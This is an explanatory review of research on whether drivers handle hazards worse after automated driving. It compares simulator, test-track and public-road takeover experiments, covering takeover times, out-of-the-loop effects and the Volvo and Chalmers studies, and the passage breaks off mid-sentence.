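# Whether drivers can handle the unexpected after a period of automated driving

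## How a driver takes back control from an automated car

An automated car drives itself for part of a journey, and the person in the driver's seat may meanwhile read, watch a film or play a game. When the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as a road-work zone, it gives a takeover request, which is a sound, light or vibration signalling that the driver must start driving again. A hazard may follow within seconds. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to find out whether drivers deal with such a hazard worse after a period of automated driving than if they had been driving all along. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that studies of these handovers have multiplied since about 2010.

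### Who has to watch the road

The usual scale for automation in cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is important for handovers. At Level 2, which is assisted driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and stays responsible for whatever happens. At Level 3, which is automated driving, the driver may look away until the car asks them to drive. PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, words the driver's duty as "You must constantly supervise" at Level 2 and "When the feature requests, you must drive" at Level 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats Levels 3 to 5 as performing the complete driving task, and *Levels of Automation*, a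 chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, sums up Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor".

Pipkorn (2022) points out in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis based on experiments with real cars, that assisted driving has no handover in the strict sense. The driver remains responsible throughout and has to step in with or without a warning. A common example is the cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Assisted systems have trouble with cut-outs, and the driver is supposed to notice and steer. An automated car has to handle the cut-out itself or ask the driver to take over beforehand. Results for one kind of driving therefore do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

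Pipkorn places automated driving closer to Level 4 than Level 3, and assumes the car will stop itself safely if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The driver has the same role as at Level 3, but such a car leaves more margin for a driver who fails to respond.

Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3 for now. China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) describes a mandatory Chinese standard, due to take effect in July 2027, that requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

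### One handover from start to finish

Pipkorn describes a typical case. An automated car follows another car along a rural road while its driver plays a game on a tablet. Road works lie ahead, out of sight behind the car in front, but the automated car has already received their position by radio from another vehicle. The handover then goes as follows:

1. Takeover request. The car signals that the driver must resume driving.
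2. First glance. The driver looks up from the tablet, either at the road or at the instrument panel.
3. Hands on the wheel. The driver puts the tablet away and takes hold of the steering wheel.
4. Automation off. The driver presses two buttons on the wheel, and from this moment drives manually with full responsibility.
5. Hazard onset. The car in front changes lanes and the first traffic cones come into view.
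6. Evasive action. The driver steers or brakes to avoid the cones.
7. Steady driving. The driver is through the road works and holds speed and lane position normally again.

Drivers do not all go through the early steps in this order or at the same pace. The preparation phase covers everything they do between the request and the first evasive action, and what it involves depends partly on the car. Pipkorn's participants had to hold the two buttons down for about 0.6 seconds, whereas in many simulator studies turning the wheel or pressing the brake also switched the automation off, so drivers could take over and swerve in a single movement.

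The hazard can also appear at different times. In the example, it appears after the driver has taken over. In the typical simulator study, it appears at the same moment as the request, so the driver has to do everything on the list with the obstacle already in view. Much of the disagreement over automated driving comes from this difference.

Takeover time runs from the request until the driver has switched the automation off, though some studies use a different endpoint. The international standard ISO 21959 defines the endpoint as the start of manual driving, and Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some take it to mean the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand back on the wheel or a press of the button. Others use the first deliberate input, commonly a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. A driver who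 presses the button after 3 seconds and first steers after 5 would have a takeover time of 3 seconds in one study and 5 in another, so published averages should be compared with care.

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the hazard. For a stationary obstacle and a car at constant speed, the time budget equals the time to collision at the moment of the request. (Many papers define the budget as the time to collision at hazard onset. That comes to the same thing only if the request and the hazard arrive together.)

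At 70 km/h a car covers 19.4 metres every second, so a driver who is asked to take over 9 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle is 175 metres away from it. If the driver switches the automation off after 2.7 seconds, roughly the average in a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues that Liang and colleagues cite, the car has travelled 53 metres and is 122 metres, or 6.3 seconds, from the obstacle. If the car in front hides the obstacle until 3 seconds before impact, the driver first sees it from 58 metres away. That distance is short, but by then the driver has both hands on the wheel and has been driving for more than 3 seconds.

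The mean takeover times in the meta-analysis averaged 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers. A car at 70 km/h travels 385 metres in 19.79 seconds, more than twice the distance in the example. Some of the spread arises because drivers generally take longer when they have more time available, so a long takeover time is weak evidence that a driver could not have been faster.

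### Out of the loop

Concern about people taking over from automation predates automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who try to remove the unreliable human from a system still leave that person with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One such task is taking over when something goes wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

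Bainbridge gave two main reasons to expect trouble when an operator takes over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent a long time watching the automatic controls may overcorrect like a beginner. Operators also need time to work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on.

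Drivers lose their skills much more slowly than they lose track of the traffic. Half an hour in an automated car is unlikely to make anyone forget how to drive, although some researchers suspect that the fine calibration between what drivers see and how they steer may worsen sooner. Losing track of the traffic takes only a few seconds of looking down. An experiment with a single automated drive can therefore test whether drivers have lost track of the traffic, but it can show very little about what years of automated driving would do to their skills. It is also unclear how well the comparison with control rooms applies to driving. A road is much easier to take in than an industrial plant, and the number of seconds a driver needs to do so has to be measured.

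The phrase "out of the loop" comes from engineering, where a control loop is the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace an early use to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. Experiments in the following years found that pilots who were out of the manual control loop were slower to notice changes in an aircraft's handling and recovered less well. Endsley and Kiris formalised the concept in 1995 as the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They argued that people who work with automation are worse at detecting its errors and at doing the task by hand than people who habitually do it by hand. Much as Bainbridge had, they attributed this to lost manual skill and lost awareness of what the system is doing.

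Merat and colleagues separate physical control of the car from monitoring of the driving situation. A driver who does both is "in the loop". A driver who monitors while the car steers and brakes is "on the loop", as assisted driving requires. A driver who does not monitor is "out of the loop", even if they are steering by hand while daydreaming. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuum of engagement. Most discussion of automated driving concerns drivers who neither control the car nor monitor the road, which a Level 3 car permits.

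Research sometimes fails to distinguish being out of the loop from driving badly as a result. Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume a driver was out of the loop if the driver responded worse to an impending collision than in manual driving, for example by braking later or steering less efficiently. Taken alone, that inference is circular, because it uses a slow response to prove that the driver was out of the loop and then explains the slow response by the driver being out of the loop. Merat and colleagues add that researchers also need evidence on monitoring, usually from eye tracking.

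### Why the comparison needs a baseline

Switching off the automation shows little about how well a driver will cope afterwards. In Pipkorn's public-road experiment, a few participants pressed the buttons to switch it off without having glanced at the road ahead, yet their takeover times could look excellent. To learn how well drivers cope, researchers have to measure the driving itself: whether the car hit the obstacle, the smallest time to collision it reached, and how hard the driver braked or swerved. Researchers have not agreed on how to combine these measures into a judgement of success.

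Such figures mean little without a baseline, a drive without automation in which participants meet the same hazard. An aftereffect of automation is a difference between how people drive after it has been switched off and how they drive in the baseline. Suppose that one driver in five hits an obstacle after automated driving. If one in five also hits it after driving manually, the experiment gives no reason to blame the automation, since people need time to react and some obstacles appear too late for anyone to avoid.

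The baseline can affect an experiment's results. Some experiments use manual driving as the baseline, while others use adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead while the driver steers. Several studies that Pipkorn cites found that adaptive cruise control by itself makes drivers brake later in an emergency. If so, an aftereffect will tend to look smaller against adaptive cruise control than against manual driving.

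Even with a good baseline, differences in timing can distort the comparison. Baseline drivers already have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel when the hazard appears, while drivers who receive a takeover request at that moment still have to put down a tablet. The resulting delay could kill someone on a road, but it does not show that automation has impaired the driver's judgement or steering. Pipkorn calls this delay the preparation-action-time consequence. Researchers can separate it from any mental effect only if the request comes early enough for drivers to finish preparing before they see the hazard.

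### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

Researchers can use simulators to stage a likely crash without hurting anyone, and to give every participant the same traffic and timing. But participants know they are safe and may take risks they would avoid in a real car. The forces they would feel through the seat and steering wheel are also artificial or absent. Comparisons with real driving suggest that simulator results tend to match the direction of an effect but are less reliable on its size, which is a problem here because much of the dispute is about size.

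On a test track, the car and its motion are real, and researchers can still stage a hazard repeatedly with cones, a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car. Ethics limits how dangerous the hazard may be. A test leader or safety driver is often on board, which may affect how people behave, and there is no ordinary traffic. Public roads have ordinary traffic, but researchers cannot responsibly put an obstacle in front of participants there. Road experiments mainly show how people respond to a request to take over and where they look, but do not show whether those people would have avoided a crash.

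Studies with real cars are also difficult because they need a working automated car. Most researchers instead use a Wizard-of-Oz car, which seems to drive itself but is controlled by a hidden person. Pipkorn used a Volvo with a second steering wheel and pedals at the middle of the back seat, out of the participant's view. The participant sat in the normal driver's seat and drove the car after a takeover.

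Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues used the reverse arrangement in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Eight professional driving assessors sat one at a time in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a plywood partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a television screen. A professional driver in front drove throughout, including after each supposed takeover. The researchers had told the assessors that the automation was simulated. Researchers can use a car like this to study what people attend to and when they would want to take over, but not how well they would steer around an obstacle, so only the Volvo type of car can be used to test for aftereffects on driving.

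This work supports three positions. The first, based mostly on simulator studies, is that a period of automated driving makes drivers respond more slowly and less smoothly to a hazard they meet soon after taking over. The second, from the test track, is that drivers do about as well as in the baseline if the request to take over comes early enough for them to prepare before the hazard appears. The third is that the worst failures occur in assisted driving, where some drivers look straight at an obstacle and do nothing because they expect the car to act.

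## The case that automated driving impairs the driver afterwards

Most of the simulator evidence for impairment comes from one kind of experiment. The driver is busy with a tablet when the takeover request sounds, just as the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. Drivers who have just come out of automation usually start to brake or steer later than people who meet the same obstacle while driving by hand. They also tend to come closer to hitting it, and in some experiments they brake and swerve much harder.

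Part of that delay is only the time drivers need to prepare, so the stronger evidence of impairment comes from cases that lost time doesn't explain well. Drivers who kept their eyes on the road during automation also responded late. Drivers coming out of automation let the obstacle get closer even after researchers accounted for their late start. Drivers who chose when to take over from assisted driving, with no emergency, still controlled the car a little less steadily.

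### Later and harsher responses

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, ran an early version of this experiment at BMW, in a simulator that moves to imitate some of the forces of driving. The participants were BMW employees, aged about 28 on average. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes at up to 120 km/h, the car in front swerved, revealing an accident 5 or 7 seconds ahead. The next lane was empty, so drivers could stop or change lanes. A separate group drove by hand, with no other task and no warning sound.

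With 5 seconds' warning, drivers coming out of automation first braked after 2.1 seconds and first steered after 2.3 seconds, on average. Manual drivers took 1.2 seconds to do one or the other, excluding one who acted before the accident came into view. The difference in how hard they braked and swerved was larger. Gold and colleagues recorded each driver's highest acceleration, counting both braking and swerving. With 5 seconds' warning, it averaged 6.8 m/s² after automation and 2.9 m/s² in manual driving. With 7 seconds, it averaged 5.7 m/s² and 1.8 m/s². Tyres on a dry road can manage roughly 10 m/s² before they slide, so the drivers coming out of automation had much less grip in reserve.

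Two of the 15 drivers who had 5 seconds to respond after automation swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most of those who moved into the next lane did not look over their shoulder first. This did no harm in the simulator, where the lane was empty, but on a real motorway it could have caused a second crash.

One difference in these results is hard to explain by lost time. After automated driving, drivers given 7 seconds began to act late, but they still had more time left at that point than manual drivers given 5 seconds. Yet they reached about twice the acceleration, 5.7 against 2.9 m/s². Gold and colleagues concluded that two extra seconds could not fully make up for having been out of the loop. However, the two groups had only 13 and 5 drivers, and the paper reported no statistical test of the difference.

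If the automation cuts out only 2 seconds before road works, some drivers leave their lane or hit something even when they have been watching the road. For drivers who are watching, 5 seconds is usually enough. These failures help to set a minimum warning time, but the evidence for them doesn't include a comparison with manual driving. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues also found that short warnings tend to produce quick but poor takeovers. Longer warnings help up to a point, after which drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm.

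Happee, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres*, reanalysed 243 evasive manoeuvres from the BMW data and a 2014 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in the same simulator. In the 2014 experiment, 48 drivers each met four obstacles with 7 seconds' warning. One group drove by hand while doing a memory task that left their eyes free. A second group did the same task while using automation, and looked at the road almost all the time. A third group used automation while doing a visual task on a screen below the dashboard. All three groups heard the same warning tone.

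Across both experiments, automation delayed the first braking or steering by 0.64 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 21 metres. In the 2014 data, manual drivers first acted after 1.78 seconds on average, compared with 2.40 seconds for drivers using automation who watched the road and 2.41 seconds for those who watched the screen. Watching the road therefore made almost no difference to the delay. Drivers watching the road probably still had to move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, which may explain some or all of the delay.

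The results for time to collision seem to be the best simulator evidence that automation does more than delay the driver's first action. The minimum time to collision before drivers cleared the obstacle averaged 2.9 seconds in manual driving, 2.4 seconds after automation with eyes on the road and 1.9 seconds after automation with eyes on the screen. Automation still had a significant effect when Happee and colleagues controlled for how much time each driver had left when they first acted. Drivers were also more likely to let the time to collision fall below 1 second, a common threshold for a critical encounter, after automation than in manual driving.

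The evidence on collisions is much weaker. Drivers hit the obstacle four times in 166 manoeuvres after automation and never in 77 manual ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). In all four collisions, the driver had been doing the visual task. In two of them, the driver had stopped just short of the obstacle and hit it while trying to squeeze past, because the simulated car had no reverse gear. Cars strayed over the edge of the road in 18% of all manoeuvres, with no significant difference between automated and manual driving. Happee and colleagues left out drivers who took no evasive action or passed the obstacle on the hard shoulder, so some of the worst responses may be missing from these counts.

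The reanalysis also gives reason to doubt that people drive much more harshly after automation. In the 2014 data, the highest acceleration averaged 5.6 m/s² for manual drivers and for automated drivers with their eyes on the road, and 5.9 m/s² for those with their eyes on the screen. The gap of two to three times had almost disappeared. The change came mostly from the manual drivers, who only had to drive in 2013 but also had the memory task in 2014. Traffic probably contributed too, since cars on both sides forced people to brake in one of the four situations. The increase in steering after automation was no longer significant once Happee and colleagues allowed for the late start.

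A much shorter automated drive can produce a similar delay. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, gave 16 young drivers one minute of automation at a time in a desktop simulator. Each participant drove by hand, watched the road during automation, and read aloud from an iPad during automation, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses across conditions. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead, and the automation switched off with a beep.

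Drivers first steered significantly later after automation than in manual driving, and reached higher sideways acceleration, whether they had been reading or watching the road. Louw and colleagues conclude that drivers who watched the road did not differ from manual drivers, which contradicts both of these results. Nobody hit the stationary vehicle. In some trials drivers had to choose a lane according to the vehicle's colour, and they chose correctly at least 98% of the time. Automation seems to have affected how they moved the car more than what they decided to do. The trials were repetitive, so drivers probably learned to expect the obstacle and may have responded better than they would to a real surprise.

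The main exception is an experiment that Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath reported for the German insurers' accident research body in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. They tested 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in August 2015. One group drove manually, while the other three used automation and either watched the road, read newspaper articles or played Tetris. Each automated drive lasted around five minutes. The manual drivers received a warning at the point where the others received a takeover request.

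After automation, drivers were up to 5 seconds slower to look at their mirrors and speedometer. But when something critical happened immediately after the request to take over, they braked no later than manual drivers and left no less distance to the car ahead. They also had collisions and critical situations about as often. Drivers who had been strongly distracted drove somewhat more slowly afterwards, which Kuehn and colleagues interpreted as caution.

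The car's behaviour may account for much of this. It kept steering, and braked when necessary, until the driver switched the automation off. If the driver had not taken over within 10 seconds, it stopped by itself, and some drivers needed it to. In Radlmayr's experiment, by contrast, the automation switched off at the moment of the request, and the car slowed only slightly until the driver acted. The insurers' result therefore suggests that a car can protect a driver who is slow to take over, but it does not show that drivers took over quickly.

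The experiments also differ in what the manual drivers had to deal with:

| Experiment | Warning time | Manual baseline | First action after automation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 5 or 7 s | No other task, no warning | About twice as late | None reported |
| 2014 data in Happee and colleagues | 7 s | Memory task, same warning tone | About 0.6 s later | 4 after automation, 0 manual |
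| Louw and colleagues, 2015 | 6.5 s | No other task, no beep | Steering later | None |
| Kuehn and colleagues, tested 2015 | Car stopped itself after 10 s without a takeover | No other task, same warning | Braking not delayed | Similar extent in both |

### Driving habits carried over from the automation

Automation could also change how people choose to drive after they have readjusted to manual driving. Automated cars in a convoy can follow one another more closely than human drivers normally would, because they respond faster. A person who has ridden in such a convoy for a while may come to see a short gap as normal.

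Happee and colleagues summarise a 2014 simulator study by Skottke and colleagues, in which people often followed the car ahead more closely after automated driving, tending towards the distance the automation had kept. They also held their lane a little less steadily, with the standard deviation of their lane position rising from 0.18 metres in manual driving to 0.22 metres after automation.

A shorter gap can turn an ordinary hazard into a crash. If two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as their reaction time. A driver with a normal reaction time of 1.2 seconds, the average for manual drivers in Gold's 5-second group, would stop in time from a 2-second gap but not from a 1-second gap.

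An earlier takeover request would not obviously help, since a driver can have both hands on the wheel and a good view of the traffic and still follow too closely. That makes carry-over harder for carmakers to solve than slow preparation. But the effect should depend on how the automated car drives. If people copy its short gaps, they might also copy longer ones, and a cautious car could conceivably leave its driver more cautious. Skottke's result therefore applies mainly to automation that follows closely.

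### An outdated picture of the traffic

The most common explanation for poor takeovers is that drivers lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a tablet can see a blocked lane almost at once, but needs longer to find out whether the next lane is free, how fast the car behind is approaching, or how fast their own car is going.

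This explanation fits the missing shoulder checks in Gold's experiment, the late mirror glances in the insurers' experiment, and the smaller time to collision that Happee and colleagues found among drivers who had been looking at a screen. It fits the late start less well, because drivers in Radlmayr's experiment who looked at the road were as late as those who did not, and Louw and colleagues also found no advantage from watching the road. They concluded that physically controlling the car matters most. Drivers may also take in little when they look at the road during automation, particularly if they are doing a memory task at the same time.

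*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined more directly which parts of a takeover depend on situation awareness. In a simulator at Delft, 57 drivers each took over nine times at about 100 km/h, 7 seconds before they would have reached a crash. During automation, they did memory tasks of varying difficulty in light or heavy traffic. The researchers measured situation awareness with questionnaires and eye tracking. They also measured "spare capacity", the driver's ability to handle the task minus its demands, again partly from the driver's own ratings.

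The researchers then trained statistical models to predict each part of the takeover, first from stable characteristics such as age and driving experience, and then with the other measures added. Adding situation awareness reduced the typical prediction error by 9% for the time drivers took to press the takeover button and by 10% for the time they took to look at the road. Adding spare capacity to driver characteristics did not significantly improve either prediction. In predictions of how hard drivers steered, accelerated and braked, spare capacity reduced the error by 10 to 14%, while situation awareness made no significant difference. Neither measure helped to predict the smallest time to collision.

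If these results are right, drivers who understand the traffic around them respond sooner but do not necessarily drive more smoothly. A display that summarises the traffic, as Kuehn and colleagues recommend, might then speed up the first reaction but do little to improve the manoeuvre that follows.

The experiment had no manual baseline, so it explains differences between takeovers but cannot show that automation caused any of them. Drivers also filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, and someone who has just swerved violently is likely to say that the task was hard and that they handled it badly. The rough driving would then have caused the low rating, not the other way round. The eye-tracking measures do not rely on memory, but drivers may also look at their mirrors for longer because the manoeuvre is going badly.

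### Too little to do

A person with little to do becomes less alert, and may not be able to give full attention as soon as it is needed. Researchers call this underload. Underload differs from having an outdated picture of the traffic, because an underloaded driver can be looking at the road and still respond slowly.

Automation substantially reduces drivers' workload, according to a 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues, cited by Happee and colleagues. This reduction doesn't necessarily harm drivers when they take over, but Liang and colleagues' simulator experiment offers some evidence that it does. Of all the measures, drivers' ratings of how alert they had been before the takeover request best predicted how quickly they pressed the takeover button. However, drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so a quick response may have led them to remember being alert.

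Underload is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for most of the simulator results, because the researchers gave participants plenty to do. Gold's drivers had a demanding visual task. Radlmayr's drivers were doing either that task or the memory task when the obstacle appeared, and one of Kuehn's groups was playing Tetris. Participants in Louw's experiment who only watched the road did so for one minute, which is hardly long enough to become drowsy.

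Underload is more plausible for a driver who sits through a long motorway journey with nothing to do. Kuehn and colleagues mention early results from a follow-up experiment in which drivers without another task could not stay alert over extended periods of automation, especially if they were short of sleep. If so, a game or film could help keep drivers awake but leave them with little idea of the traffic. Experiments that compare distracted drivers with drivers who watch the road for only a few minutes would not show that benefit.

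### Steering no longer tuned to the car

Drivers learn how much a car turns for a given movement of the wheel, and how much it slows for a given push on the brake. Both change with speed, load and road surface, and drivers keep correcting for them as they drive. They get no such feedback with their hands off the wheel. If the car is now going faster than when they last steered it, the same movement of the wheel will have a larger effect than they expect. On this theory, a driver who is alert and knows where every other car is could still steer badly for the first few seconds after taking over.

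The most direct way to test the theory is to change the car's steering response during the automated drive and see whether drivers misjudge their first steering movements when they take over. Ordinary takeover experiments do not isolate this effect, because a driver facing a sudden obstacle may steer roughly out of haste or surprise.

*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) examined drivers who took back control without time pressure. In a simulator at Leeds, 29 participants repeatedly overtook slower cars on a motorway. In one drive they did this by hand throughout. In another they used assisted driving between overtakes and had to switch it off themselves each time. They had no takeover request to answer and no obstacle to avoid, and the overtaking lane was always empty.

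Drivers coming out of assisted driving signalled 7.1 seconds after the slow car appeared, compared with 6.0 seconds in manual driving. Their peak sideways acceleration was higher, at 0.88 m/s² compared with 0.73 m/s², and their speed was less steady. The difference in sideways acceleration shrank after about six overtakes but did not disappear, and their speed stayed just as unsteady across all 12.

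These results fit the calibration theory fairly well, because drivers had time to look around and were already supposed to be watching the road. Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers needed to get used to the force of the pedals again. But they point out that most drivers switched the system off by turning the wheel, which required a turn of more than 2 degrees and could by itself have caused a sharper movement. They also suspect that the extra second was too short for drivers to regain full situation awareness. The difference in sideways acceleration, 0.15 m/s², is small compared with the difference of almost 4 m/s² in Gold's 5-second groups. Since the experiment used assisted driving, it is uncertain whether an automated drive with eyes off the road would have a larger effect.

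The emergency data give the theory little support. A driver who misjudges the steering should tend to overshoot the new lane or pass the obstacle at the wrong distance. Happee and colleagues found similar overshoots with and without automation, and in the 2014 data all three groups passed the obstacle with an average clearance of just under a metre. Passes with less than 25 centimetres of clearance were more common after automation, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042).

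Small steering errors are also difficult to study in a simulator. Happee and colleagues note that their projection lacked stereo vision and made short distances hard to judge, so drivers may have passed too close because they could not see where the obstacle was. Manual drivers in a simulator are also handling an unfamiliar car, which could hide a small loss of calibration in drivers who have just used automation. Happee and colleagues called for experiments with real vehicles to check the results, especially those on clearance.

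## The test-track case that drivers recover when warned early

Researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology ran two real-car experiments that gave drivers the takeover request several seconds before the hazard appeared. Nobody crashed, and although drivers who had just used automation steered and accelerated a little differently from the baseline group, the differences were much smaller than in Gold's simulator experiment. Drivers who were warned earliest steered more gently than the baseline group.

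These results make a large impairment unlikely when drivers have time to prepare, but they are weaker evidence that drivers recover completely. In the first experiment, participants had practised the hazard and always met it in manual driving first. In the second, most drivers who got the earliest warning saw the obstacle long before they had to steer around it. Both experiments were too small to rule out a crash rate of several per cent.

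### Roadworks after a short or a long automated drive

In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) tested 17 Volvo employees aged 29 to 63, none of whom developed automated driving or worked as a test driver. The participants drove a Wizard-of-Oz Volvo around a two-lane track at 60 to 70 km/h, behind a robot-controlled car. The car in front hid twelve cones, which represented roadworks, until it changed lanes. Avoiding the cones required precise steering but not an emergency manoeuvre.

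Each participant met the cones four times in about half an hour. The first two runs were manual, one for practice and one as the baseline. The other two came after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation, during which participants played a game on a tablet mounted on the dashboard. Nine participants had the shorter automated drive first, and eight had the longer one first.

The simulated system worked only at low speed and behind another car. It gave a takeover request when the car in front sped up. The request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones appeared and 9 to 11 seconds before the driver would reach them. Participants heard a tone, felt the seat belt tighten and saw a message on the instrument panel. Most looked up and took hold of the wheel within 2 seconds.

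| Average result | Manual baseline | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Drivers whose first button press failed | – | 0 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Time to collision when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Highest forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
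| Largest steering-wheel angle | 15.8° | 17.1° | 19.1° |

After the longer drive, four drivers let go of the two steering-wheel buttons too soon and had to press them again. Without these four, the average takeover time for that drive falls to 3.12 seconds, close to the figure for the shorter drive. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that the buttons caused most of the extra delay. Drivers were used to cruise control, which usually needs only a click, and three of the four did the longer drive last, when the most time had passed since they practised with the buttons. Carmakers could fix this with a better design. But a driver who fumbles with a button on a real road loses the same time, so the average that includes these four is more relevant for the car tested.

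By the time the cones appeared, all but three drivers had their hands on the wheel and had switched off the automation. The three exceptions all occurred after the longer drive, but those drivers also avoided hitting any cones.

On average, drivers began to steer earlier after automated driving than in the manual baseline. The difference was clear after the shorter automated drive and less certain after the longer one. Timing also varied more after the longer drive, where the standard deviation of the time to collision at the start of steering was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.21 seconds in manual driving. Some drivers therefore probably steered later after automation than they had in manual driving.

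The increases in acceleration were small, and Pipkorn and colleagues seem right to consider the effects mild. Averaged over the two automated drives, peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in manual driving, compared with two to three times in Gold's experiment. They also point out that sideways acceleration stayed below 2.5 m/s², while researchers usually count a steering movement as evasive only above about 4 m/s².

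Part of the increase probably has nothing to do with how well drivers could steer. Their car tended to slow slightly after the takeover, perhaps while they felt for the accelerator, and the car in front had meanwhile sped up. The researchers had asked drivers to follow that car closely, so the drivers may simply have been catching up.

Higher speed also raises sideways acceleration, which grows with the square of speed on the same path. Going from 64.7 to 68 km/h would raise the manual figure of 1.28 m/s² to about 1.42 m/s². That would explain roughly three quarters of the increase after the shorter drive and half of it after the longer one. The true shares may be lower, because the cars were fastest towards the end of the measured stretch, which may not be where they turned hardest.

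Speed explains the larger steering angle less well. A car going 5% faster needs only slightly more steering to follow the same path, but drivers turned the wheel 21% further after the longer drive. The extra steering might reflect the loss of calibration between driver and car that some researchers expect, though Pipkorn and colleagues leave the question open. If drivers did lose some calibration, the loss was too small to cause trouble at this speed.

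### Practice and following distance

The manual baseline always came before the automated runs. By the time participants took over from automation, they had already driven through the cones at least twice, and practice may have made their steering earlier and smoother. Any such improvement could hide a harmful effect of automation of about the same size. Alternating the short and long drives does not remove this problem, because both always came after the baseline. The separate practice run reduces it somewhat, since people often learn most on their first attempt.

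Pipkorn and colleagues mention practice as one possible reason they found no delay. In the later thesis, Pipkorn describes the roadworks as "expected and practiced beforehand" and presents the second experiment as a test with a less predictable hazard.

Following distance could also have favoured the automated runs. During automation, the hidden driver stayed 2.5 seconds behind the car in front. That car turned away 1.5 seconds before the first cone, so the participant had about 4 seconds left when the cones came into view. In the manual runs, participants chose their own distance, and someone following 2 seconds behind would have had only 3.5 seconds. This half-second difference is larger than the advantage in steering time after automation, which was 0.36 seconds after the shorter drive and 0.18 seconds after the longer one.

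The earlier steering is therefore poor evidence that automation left drivers as quick as before. The experiment better supports the more modest claim that people who have been playing a game can take over and steer accurately within about 10 seconds when they have a good idea of what lies ahead. Many real takeovers may be like this, such as those before a motorway exit or well-signed roadworks, but a hazard the driver does not expect is harder to handle.

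### A stationary car after half an hour of automation

In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) used a cut-out to test such a hazard. They randomly assigned Volvo employees to three groups. Each person met the obstacle only once, so neither practice nor run order could affect the comparison. The final sample had 48 people aged 22 to 56.

All three groups followed a robot-controlled car for 30 minutes at 50 to 70 km/h, with a 2-second gap. The lead car then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car, an inflatable copy that does little damage if hit. The participant was about 3 seconds away and had to steer or brake.

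Fifteen people drove with adaptive cruise control, steered for themselves throughout and received no warning. The other 33 used simulated automation. Seventeen of them received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and 16 received it 18 seconds before. The late request left about 6 seconds to prepare before the cut-out, and the early request left about 15. The researchers chose 6 seconds because drivers in an earlier study with a similar car had needed up to 6 seconds to switch the automation off.

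Pipkorn and colleagues used cruise control as the baseline so that everyone would be at the same distance from the car in front when it moved away. This avoids the problem with following distance in the roadworks experiment, but it may make any aftereffect look smaller.

Participants in the automated groups could bring a magazine, a notebook or a phone. When the request came, 17 of the 33 were looking at something of this kind, 11 were looking at the road and five were looking elsewhere. None of them had their hands on the wheel. They prepared as follows:

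| Average time after the request | Late request (9 s) | Early request (18 s) |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the instrument panel | 0.78 s | 0.76 s |
| First hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First glance at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Start of the last unbroken look at the road | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

The first four steps took about the same time in both groups, which makes sense because both saw the same message and couldn't tell from it how far away the obstacle was. A review of mostly simulator studies by McDonald and colleagues (2019) had suggested that a time budget 9 seconds longer would add 2.43 seconds to the takeover time. Here it added only 0.58 seconds (95% interval −0.63 to 1.8 seconds). Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who can already see a hazard wait until it becomes urgent, while drivers who see nothing unusual simply respond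 to the request.

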